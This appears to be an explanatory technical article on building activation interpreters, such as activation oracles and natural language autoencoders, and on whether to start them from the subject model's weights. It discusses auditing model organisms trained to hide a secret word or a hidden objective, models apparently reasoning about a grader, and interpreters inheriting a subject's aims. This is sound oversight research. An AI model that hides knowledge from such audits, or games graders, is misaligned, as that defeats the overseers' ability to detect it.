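# Choosing the starting weights of an activation interpreter: a copy of the subject model or an independent model

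## What an activation interpreter is and what its starting weights change

An activation interpreter is a neural network trained to describe in words what the internal activations of another network, the subject model, contain. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model computes with, and they can encode much that the model's text leaves out, such as a fact that a developer trained it to withhold. Interpreters let researchers look for that content directly. Most interpreters are themselves language models, so their builders have to choose starting weights. They usually start from a copy of the subject model or of a close relative, which makes a copied interpreter. An independent interpreter starts from a different model family or from random weights.

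### Activations, injection and adapters

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector of numbers for each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

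$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here the attention module, Attn, brings in information from other token positions, $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that addition, and the MLP block transforms each position separately. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Because each layer only adds to this vector, an activation equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. It can therefore hold much more than the identity of its token. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, and the output changed from "Great Britain" to "the Great Depression" and then to Alexander himself.

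Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the architecture singles out the individual axes of the residual stream, so a concept may lie along any direction. There is therefore no particular reason to expect two separately trained networks to represent "tree" with the same direction. An exact copy of a network uses the same directions as the original, which is the simplest reason for starting an interpreter from the subject's weights.

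Our running example is based on the party game Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned 20 separate versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, to lead a user towards a secret word without stating it. Models like these, which researchers deliberately give a known trait to test detection methods, are called model organisms. In the version whose secret is "tree", the word appears in neither the prompt nor the model's replies, so an investigator must recover it from the activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activation Oracles* with an interpreter that answers free-form questions, which they call an activation oracle.

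They first run the subject on a prompt that does not mention the secret and save its activations, for instance the one at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They then write a second prompt for the interpreter, containing the number of the layer the activations came from, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question such as "What is the secret word?" While the interpreter processes this prompt, an injection step places each saved activation $v$ into the interpreter's own residual stream at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer:

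$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula keeps the direction of $v$ and rescales it to the length of $h$, the vector already at that position. The interpreter then runs its remaining layers and writes an answer. Some other methods overwrite $h$ instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues dropped that option because the activations at the placeholders grew too large during training, by about five orders of magnitude according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). Methods also differ in where they inject activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an oracle that receives activations from every layer of the subject at its own corresponding layer, which assumes that the two networks have matching layers.

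Adding $v$ to $h$ works only if the two vectors have the same number of entries, which they always do when the interpreter is a copy of the subject model. An interpreter with a different width needs a projection, a learned linear map from the subject's activation space to its own.

Builders usually teach a copy to answer such questions by freezing its original weights and training a LoRA adapter. The adapter adds a correction $BA$ to each chosen weight matrix $W$, where $B$ has few columns and $A$ has few rows. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses corrections of rank 16 on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Because the original weights are frozen, the finished interpreter still contains them unchanged. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, the interpreter and the subject are one chat model with two different adapters, and they share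 every other weight.

### What the interpreter computes

The interpreter's task is to produce an answer $a$ given a question $q$ and an activation $h$, where $h$ may be one vector or a sequence of them. In symbols it defines a probability distribution

$$p_\theta(a \mid q, h)$$

in which $\theta$ stands for the interpreter's weights. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses essentially this notation, with a superscript for the subject whose activations the oracle receives. A language model builds the distribution one token at a time, each token depending on the question, the activation and the tokens already written.

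This distribution gives some answer for every $h$, even for random noise. If the activation is taken away altogether, $p_\theta(a \mid q)$ remains, the interpreter's guess from the question alone. "Tree" is a fairly likely guess for the secret word in a party game, so a correct answer does not by itself establish that the interpreter read anything. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, met the same difficulty with longer outputs. If an activation yields the sentence "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only the name came from the activation and the rest is the kind of thing that usually follows it. They score each output token by how much the activation raises its probability:

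$$p_\theta(a_i \mid a_{<i}, q, h) - p_\theta(a_i \mid a_{<i}, q)$$

Suppose "tree" has probability 0.40 with the activation in place and 0.05 without it. The score is then 0.35, and most of the probability comes from the activation. If "tree" already has probability 0.38 without the activation, the score is only 0.02, so the answer was mostly a guess and the activation added little.

A confabulation is a fluent statement that the activation does not support. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers by the AI company Anthropic, reports that an interpreter applied to a couplet about a rabbit wrongly described the text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". On the Taboo models, the oracle of Karvonen and colleagues gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, but about four in five of its answers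 were still wrong. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty, so it often gave an answer even when its confidence was low.

Starting weights affect this distribution in two ways. They determine how much of $h$ the network can use before any training on activations. They also supply the general knowledge the network uses to turn a partial reading into a complete answer, and that knowledge can add things that were never in the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the injection point may enrich what was injected. Anthropic's account of activation oracles gives the example of a subject that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An interpreter trained to predict demographics could infer this from those facts and wrongly attribute the inference to the subject. A copied interpreter would at least draw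 on knowledge that the subject also has, whereas an independent one might add facts that the subject never learned.

### Four choices that are easy to run together

In the Taboo experiment, the interpreter starts from the ordinary Gemma-2-9B-IT and the subject is a fine-tuned version of it, so the two are different networks, even though Karvonen and colleagues describe their setting as a model explaining its own activations. The phrase "its own" covers four separate decisions, and a builder can change any one without changing the others. The first row below gives the published set-up, and each later row shows a single hypothetical change to it.

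| Set-up | Starting weights | Source of the training activations | Model read in use | Who writes the training answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Gemma-2-9B-IT | The "tree" model | Another language model, existing datasets and the source text |
| Different start | Qwen3-8B, with a projection | Same | Same | Same |
| Different training activations | Same | The "tree" model | Same | Same |
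| Different model read | Same | Same | The "moon" model | Same |
| Different answers | Same | Same | Same | Human annotators |

Published work contains versions of most of these changes. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) calls the starting weights the "verbalizer backbone" to distinguish them from the model under study. Its interpreters explain directions that a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into recurring components) finds in a language model. When the directions come from a model other than the backbone, an extra map converts them to the backbone's space.

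The model an interpreter reads in use can also differ from the one whose activations it was trained on. Every oracle in *Activation Oracles* learned from the activations of an original instruction-tuned model and then read fine-tuned variants without further training. One interpreter can therefore serve for all 20 Taboo models. Its success on them is evidence that an interpreter trained on one model can also read that model's close descendants, at least when the fine-tuning is narrow. Karvonen and colleagues caution that realistic post-training changes a model in richer ways than the fine-tuning in their test cases does.

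Some training answers come directly from the corpus, as when the task is to predict the text before or after a saved activation. Answers to questions about a model's hidden instructions have to be written, and a proprietary language model unrelated to the interpreter wrote them. Whoever writes the answers can have a lasting influence on the interpreter. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave interpreters copied from their subjects a warm start, a first round of supervised training that teaches the network to write sensible text. This training used summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had short paragraphs under bold topic headings. The interpreters kept that style through the main training that followed, even though it used no written answers.

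When an interpreter fails, for example by never producing the word "tree", the cause may be its starting weights, training activations that contained nothing comparable, or a label writer that never supplied that kind of answer. Replacing the starting weights would fix only the first problem.

### The range of starting weights

The closest possible starting weights for an interpreter of the "tree" model are those of the "tree" model itself, which include its secret. The next closest are those of its ancestor, the earlier checkpoint it was made from, here Gemma-2-9B-IT. Auditors of model organisms often start from the ancestor. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle built from the base model to examine whether a fine-tuned model represents its situation as a test or as real deployment. A sibling is another descendant of the same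 ancestor. If a developer had fine-tuned the subject directly from the pretrained Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-9B-IT would be its sibling, and a convenient start because it already answers questions.

A larger model from the subject's family is neither a copy of the subject nor fully independent of it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of the chat model Vicuna to decode activations from the 7-billion-parameter version, reasoning that a more capable model can express more of what an activation holds. Models of different sizes in a family are usually trained separately, sharing much of their data and method but no weights. Their activations also differ in width, so the larger model needs a mapping from the subject's activations to its own, much as an unrelated model would.

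An interpreter can also start from a model outside the subject model's family, made by another developer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a single framework for explaining activations across models. At the far end of the range, a randomly initialised interpreter would inherit nothing from any model, but it would have to learn to write as well as to read activations. The training set in *Activation Oracles* holds only about 65 million tokens, a small fraction of what language models ordinarily learn from.

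### How copying became the default

The first methods involved no training, so there was little alternative to using a copy of the subject model. In early 2024, *Patchscopes* and *SelfIE* each placed an activation into a second run of a language model, typically the same model, with a prompt asking it to repeat or describe the message. SelfIE could identify the states of objects in a text-based game about as well as a linear probe (a simple classifier) trained on 100 labelled samples. But an ordinary model never receives another run's activations in place of its own, and Barez and colleagues note that this unfamiliar input can distort or lose content. In December 2024, *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt) introduced supervised training by fine-tuning a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers. Activation oracles followed in December 2025 with broader training data. In May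 2026 came natural language autoencoders (NLAs), in which one copy of the subject turns an activation into text, a second copy rebuilds the activation from that text, and the quality of the rebuilding serves as the training signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the copy that writes the text produced nonsense before its warm start, because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token embedding.

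If a copy needs training anyway, the case for using one depends on what its shared weights add to that training. Barez and colleagues list what they call the privileged access hypothesis among the field's unproven assumptions. It holds that a suitably prompted model interpreting itself can access internal variables that observing its behaviour from outside does not reliably reveal. In support of this hypothesis, Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could. By contrast, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) claims that an interpreter built on the small Qwen3-4B outperforms interpreters matched to the larger models that supplied the activations. That interpreter also used a new training method, so the result does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

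An interpreter that starts from the subject's weights may inherit some of the subject's faults, which would count against any gain. The "tree" model, for example, was fine-tuned never to write one particular word. An interpreter that starts from it has the same habit, although its job is to write that word, so it could systematically fail to report content that is present in the activation. Starting from the ancestor, Gemma-2-9B-IT, would avoid this problem because that model never had the Taboo training. It would not help with a fault the ancestor already had, such as a false belief picked up in pretraining. A harder question is whether a copy of a subject with aims of its own might carry those aims into its reports. An independent interpreter avoids faults that are passed on only through the weights, but it can still make the same error as the subject if both models learned it from similar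 data.

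## Building an interpreter from a copy of the subject model

Researchers commonly build two kinds of interpreter from a copy of the subject model. An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions and writes a general description of each activation.

### Training an activation oracle

To build the oracle for the Taboo models, Karvonen and colleagues attach a LoRA adapter of rank 64 to all the linear layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. For each training example, they run the original model on some text and save activations from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through its layers, using each depth equally often. They then train the adapter to answer a question about those activations. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so a single network in memory can both produce the activations and answer questions about them. This lets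 the researchers compute activations during training instead of storing them. Anyone who starts from a different model has to load two networks or save the activations in advance.

The injection formula is the one from the previous section. Writing it with a strength factor $\alpha$ makes later versions easier to compare:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$. They inject after the second layer because injecting after the first lowered scores by 1 to 11% on three tasks with Llama-3.3-70B. On the two smaller open models, the choice of layer made no difference to the training loss.

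Their training set has about one million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the interpreter has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or just after the saved activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | A yes or no answer, for instance to whether a statement is true |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | An answer in words about the instructions a chat model received |

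Context prediction examples don't need a human or model to write the answers, so a builder can make as many as the available text allows. The classification examples mostly supply a single activation, because an interpreter given the activations of a whole sentence could reconstruct the sentence and classify that, without using anything else the subject had computed. Karvonen and colleagues also vary which of the last few tokens the activation comes from, because always using the same position made their interpreter generalise poorly.

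Both the variety and the quantity of training data helped. On Qwen3-8B, training on 400,000 examples that included context prediction gave better results on most measures than training on 400,000 without it, and training on the full million examples improved results further.

Training took about 10 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for Qwen3-8B, and 12 hours for Gemma-2-9B-IT. Llama-3.3-70B took 90 H200-hours, or a little under a day on four chips. This is little compute by the standards of language model training, and later groups have used similar amounts to apply the recipe to newer models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports about 36 hours on one B200, a more recent Nvidia chip, for Qwen3.6-27B.

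In that work, the adapter also missed three quarters of the layers that mix information between tokens in Qwen3.6-27B, because the original code selects layers by name and those layers' names weren't on its list. The training loss stayed too high until the researchers extended the list. Someone who copies a new architecture should check which layers the adapter covers before attributing a high training loss to the data.

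The details of the recipe vary. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Karvonen and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, took activations from one middle layer, and replaced the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained for 4,500 steps of 64 examples, or 288,000 examples. More than a third of its data concerned what the subject represents about its user, and a quarter required the oracle to give the subject's next reply or next step of reasoning.

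### Why a copy needs no projection

A copy has the same width as the subject, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives this as the reason its oracle can take activations directly. Matching width alone would not be enough, because two unrelated models can have the same width but represent the same concept with different directions. A copy starts with the subject's directions, so if a direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT stands for "tree", the later layers of the copy already contain weights that respond to it. A LoRA adapter normally starts with a correction of zero, so the interpreter is identical to the subject at the first training step.

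Even in a copy of the subject model, an activation from the middle of the network enters near the bottom, where the layers usually receive much less processed vectors. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suggest why this works as well as it does. They report that the residual stream changes direction sharply at the first layer and far less from one layer to the next after that. They hypothesize that a vector injected after the second layer therefore arrives in roughly the coordinates it had deeper in the network, but they did not test this directly.

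Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried passing each activation through a learned affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) before giving it to a copied interpreter. This helped a little in informal experiments, and they weakly recommend it. A copy can therefore work without such a map, but a small one may still help with the difference in depth.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

An NLA contains two copies of the subject model, the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut the reconstructor off at layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from, and add a learned affine map that turns its final vector into a prediction of the activation. Copying is especially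 natural for the reconstructor because the subject's first $\ell$ layers already turn text into layer-$\ell$ activations.

Let $AV$ be the verbalizer, $AR$ the reconstructor and $z$ a description. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

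Since this number depends on how much activations vary in the first place, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$. The researchers first scale every activation to length one, so the score depends only on direction.

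The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass back through its choice of discrete words. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is its negative reconstruction error. Training makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely. Suppose one description of an activation from the "tree" model mentions a guessing game, and another mentions a guessing game about a tree. If the second leads to a closer reconstruction, the verbalizer becomes more likely to name the tree.

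A plain copy writes nonsense at the start of training because its bottom layer has only received token embeddings, one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. But a middle-layer activation combines information from all the preceding text. Reinforcement learning alone did not reliably fix this. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose, so the reconstructor was decoding text that people couldn't read.

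For the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text at random points and save the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this stage the FVE is typically 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. One released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, reaches an FVE of 0.752 on text like its training data.

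The loss still does not require readable English during the second stage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that readability depends on the warm start and a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which penalizes the verbalizer for moving its word probabilities away from their values after the warm start. The format and probably some of the content of the descriptions therefore come from another model's idea of what the subject is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Zhang and Turner that tested what happens when only the warm-start text changes.

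A good reconstruction does not guarantee a good description. Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the method's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the method's decoder did. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mainly as confirmation that the reconstruction loop worked.

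NLAs also take far more compute than oracles. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Running an NLA is also compute-intensive, since it generates several hundred tokens to describe each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

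The two methods can be combined by using a trained verbalizer as the starting weights of an oracle. In the same researchers' tests on Claude Opus 4.6, these oracles performed better than ones that started from a plain copy of the subject model when both received the same question-and-answer training. But oracles first trained to predict the preceding text often performed just as well and took fewer resources to make.

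### Which checkpoint to copy

An auditor with many fine-tuned versions of one model would save compute by training a single interpreter on their common ancestor. For the 20 Taboo models, one oracle would take about 12 H100-hours, while a separate oracle for each would take 240. The difference is much greater with NLAs. Based on the compute reported for Gemma-3-27B, 20 separate NLAs would need more than 11,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would take more resources than the audit. It tested verbalizers made for four original models, unchanged, on twelve Taboo models, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

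Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well such reuse works by applying released NLAs for four original models to 20 Taboo versions of each model. For every activation, they also computed a shift, which is the squared distance between the fine-tuned model's activation and the original's at the same token of the same prompt, divided by the ordinary spread of the original's activations across neutral prompts. A shift of 1 is as large as that spread.

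| Original model | Median shift, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Reusing the original model's NLA lowered FVE only slightly for three of the four models. For Llama-3.3-70B, FVE fell sharply on Taboo prompts, although it had started higher and still ended near the level of the original Qwen model. The size of the shift explains only part of this drop, since Gemma-3-27B also shifted a lot and its FVE fell little. The clearest failure was Qwen2.5-Coder, on which the original model's NLA was unusable. Its developer had trained it on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

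An auditor can repeat this check on any new descendant, because computing the FVE requires no labels. An activation oracle has no built-in equivalent. But the check is rough, because the FVE averages over everything in an activation, including grammar and topic, and a secret word may account for a tiny share of that. An old NLA could therefore score well on a new model and still leave out what fine-tuning added.

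An auditor who keeps the ancestor's interpreter can also use it to study what fine-tuning changed. A light fine-tune mostly keeps its ancestor's directions, so the auditor can run both models on the same prompt, subtract one activation from the other and inject the difference into the interpreter. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered the secret word of most Taboo models this way. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so they did not need to find a question that would reveal the word.

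The same researchers then continued training the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on such differences, using six Taboo models and a set of word analogies. On seven Taboo models held out from training, the share of descriptions naming the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. With Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Adapting an existing interpreter may therefore avoid a full retraining for some models, but the evidence is too uneven to rely on this.

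Production models go through much heavier training than a Taboo model, which is a reason to copy something closer to the version under audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the NLAs for Anthropic's frontier models usually start from a Claude model taken after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. These NLAs also seemed to work on the pretrained model and other branches, though the researchers did not study this carefully. With an early snapshot, an interpreter that takes days to train can be ready before the final model is.

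In one experiment, the interpreter started as a copy of the audited model itself, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, "as we would when auditing a production model". The interpreter's weights therefore contained implicit knowledge of the documents that had taught the model its objective.

Anthropic now uses interpreters of this kind before releasing models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how these interpreters were used in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs helped researchers find transcripts in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading.

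When an old interpreter stops working on a new model, a builder could also keep the ancestor's weights as the starting point and train on the new model's activations, instead of copying the new model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues changed only the model being read. Their results for Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder therefore show that the old interpreters needed more training in those cases, but they don't show that the training had to start from new weights.

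### Changes to the recipes in 2026

Several groups have since tried to make copied interpreters more accurate and less vague. The two most detailed sets of tests both use Qwen3-8B as the subject model and as the interpreter's starting point, so they measure the effect of better training with the starting weights held fixed.

Bauer and colleagues changed the oracle recipe one step at a time and scored the results on AObench, a set of tests they built for the purpose. Guessing scores 0 on AObench, and the original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing the questions about system prompts with a new data set raised the score to 0.310, the largest gain from any single step. To make the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the subject's written reasoning in two and asks a question about the second part. It chooses questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but could plausibly be answered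 from its activations.

The other changes had smaller effects:

- Taking activations from 62% of the way through the network instead of 50% added about 0.025, and supplying five neighbouring layers at once added about 0.05.
- Predicting text that the subject itself had written (on-policy data), instead of web text, raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274.
- Doubling the injection strength to $\alpha = 2$ barely moved the overall score, but it improved the score for avoiding unsupported details from 79% to 85%.

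With everything combined, the oracle scored 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the capability gains marginal and see the main benefit as more specific answers that follow instructions better. They also warn that the effect of on-policy text is hard to isolate, because the new questions also come from the subject model's own reasoning.

Some of their most useful advice is to draw several answers and keep only the cases where most of them agree, which requires no retraining. On the Taboo task, single answers from one activation were right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases were left. An auditor who can leave most cases unanswered can therefore get much more reliable answers from the same interpreter.

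Bazzani and Mossing made comparable changes to the NLA. Their standard version was trained to read only layer 24, but it revealed six of the Taboo words, including "moon" and "snow", more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. They then supplied 28 layers at once while still having the reconstructor produce only layer 24. This version recovered those words more reliably and did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a weighted average of activations from earlier positions mainly helped the NLA convey the historical period of a book.

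They also used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Fifty steps of this at the end of training made checkable claims considerably more accurate, but made the verbalizer somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. Using the judge throughout training worked badly, because the verbalizer avoided errors by writing vaguer descriptions.

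Longer training also had mixed results. Results on every test improved sharply over the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing Taboo words for most of the run, but they got worse at describing how the subject had solved a mathematics problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLAs replaced details that helped little in rebuilding the activation with details that helped more. The checkpoint with the highest FVE may therefore be a worse auditing tool than an earlier one from the same run.

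## Building an interpreter from a different model

An interpreter that starts from a different model needs a component that translates the subject model's activations for it. Some builders also limit what the interpreter can produce to make its output easier to check.

### What has to be bridged

Models often differ in width. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, have 4,096 numbers, while those in Llama-3.1-70B have 8,192.

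A small example shows why equal width is not enough. Suppose that the subject and the interpreter both have a width of 2. In the subject, (1, 0) stands for "tree" and (0, 1) for "moon", but in the interpreter these meanings are swapped. The activation (0.9, 0.2) is mostly "tree" in the subject. If the builder injects it unchanged, it is mostly "moon" in the interpreter, which will probably name the wrong secret word. Multiplying by a suitable matrix first solves the problem:

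$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe directions inside Llama-3.1-8B. They also used the dot product to measure how closely each model's activations lined up with the subject model's on the same inputs.

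| Interpreter's starting model | Width | Layers | Similarity to Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 96.61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 32 | 85.27% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a fitted projection | 8,192 | 80 | 21.48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 36 | 0.10% |

Qwen3-8B has the same width as the subject model, but its directions are about as similar to the subject's as unrelated directions would be, so it needed the projection that Li and colleagues gave it. They attributed this need to a difference in width, but their list of models shows no such difference.

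The number of layers can differ too. An activation from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B comes from halfway through the network, and no layer of an 80-layer model obviously corresponds to it. This matters little for injection. Li and colleagues always insert the vector at the interpreter's embedding layer and state the subject's layer number in the prompt. Removing that number, or giving a false one, left about three quarters of the words in the descriptions unchanged.

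Models from different families also tend to have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One might keep "treehouse" whole while another splits it into "tree" and "house", so the fifth vector in one model may belong to different text from the fifth vector in the other. An interpreter can still read an activation from a model with a different tokenizer, because it receives a vector and writes its answer in its own tokens. But the difference matters when a builder compares two models position by position. Li and colleagues compared models at equal layer numbers and token positions, so mismatched text or depth may account for part of Qwen's low score.

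### The projection and its two starting points

The projection for layer $\ell$ of the subject is a matrix $\Pi_\ell$ with one row for each number in the interpreter's activations and one column for each number in the subject's. The interpreter receives $\Pi_\ell h$ in place of $h$. Going from a width of 4,096 to 8,192 takes

$$4{,}096 \times 8{,}192 = 33{,}554{,}432$$

numbers, or about 33.6 million. Li and colleagues learn a separate matrix for every layer of the subject, which comes to about 1.07 billion numbers over 32 layers. That is only about 1.5% of the weights of a 70-billion-parameter interpreter, but it is far more than an adapter usually contains.

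The simplest approach is to initialize the projection with random numbers and train it together with the interpreter on the same questions and answers. At first, the vectors the interpreter receives have no meaning in its activation space, and the training answers are the only signal for improving the projection.

The alternative is to fit the projection before this training begins. The builder runs the same text through both models and looks for the matrix that brings the subject's activations closest to the interpreter's own:

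$$\min_{\Pi_\ell}\ \lVert h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t}-\Pi_\ell\,h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the interpreter, $\mathcal{M}$ is the subject model and $t$ is the token position. The fit needs only text, without questions or answers, and Li and colleagues took theirs from the web collection FineWeb. Their formula uses the same layer number for both models. A builder could instead match layers by relative depth, for example by pairing layer 16 of 32 with layer 40 of 80.

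With Llama-3.1-70B, the fitted start gave better explanations than the random one on every measure. But the random start was at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues trained both this interpreter and its projections with LoRA. A rank-16 correction to a matrix of this size has only about 200,000 adjustable numbers, so much of a random matrix would remain random after training. Their result shows that fitting helps when later training can change the projection only slightly, but not how far a fully trainable random projection would fall behind. Qwen3-8B also started from random projections, but Li and colleagues trained all of its weights.

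A builder might avoid most of this work by using one projection for all layers. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) compared a single adapter with 32 layer-specific ones and found that the single adapter did as well or slightly better. But the model in that experiment was interpreting its own activations, so the adapter did not have to map one model's directions onto another's. The paper also suggests that much of the benefit may have come from the adapter's constant term, which steers the model towards writing useful descriptions whatever the layer. One shared projection is therefore worth trying between unrelated models, but this result is weak evidence that it would be enough.

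The choice of text for the fit also matters, because the projection is fit to match the interpreter's own activations on that text. Suppose a builder fits a projection for the "tree" model using Taboo conversations. The subject's activations contain "tree", but the interpreter's don't, because it was not trained on the secret word. The projection would therefore learn to remove the "tree" component. Fitting on ordinary text that mentions trees would instead help preserve it, since both models would represent the word. Fitting on general text that excludes the conversations under investigation is therefore safer.

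A linear projection to a narrower interpreter always discards some directions. For example, a projection from 8,192 dimensions to 4,096 sends at least half of the independent directions to zero. The lost directions may be unimportant, but we can't conclude that from a good average fit on web text, because a rarely used direction contributes little to the average.

### Decoders that generate possible inputs

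Some independent decoders generate text that the subject might have been reading, and do not answer questions about an activation. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the information in an activation by the set of inputs that would produce a similar one. For an activation $z$, this set is

$$B=\{x : D(f(x),z)\le\epsilon\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the subject's activation on input $x$, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If every input in the set has John as the subject of the sentence, but the inputs differ in everything else, then the activation encodes that the subject is John.

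There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the researchers train a decoder to propose likely ones. They run each proposal through the subject model and measure how close the resulting activation is to $z$. A person or another language model then looks for what the close proposals have in common and how they differ from the distant ones.

The decoder does not need to resemble the subject model. Six small processing blocks take the activation and a learned label for where it came from. Each decoder layer then receives the result through its own linear map, as an extra vector it can attend to. In three of the four case studies, the decoder was a two-layer transformer of width 256. The researchers mention pretrained weights only for the fourth, so these small decoders presumably started from random weights. One of these decoders worked on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from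 OpenAI, although it only had to generate sentences of one fixed type.

The fourth study examined how GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. The decoder's transformer layers started from GPT-2 Medium's pretrained weights, and only the added parts started from scratch. The researchers wanted a decoder that already knew many facts, because an activation that encodes "related to Canada" should lead it to name many Canadian things. This decoder shares no weights with the subject model but comes from the same family, so it is not fully independent.

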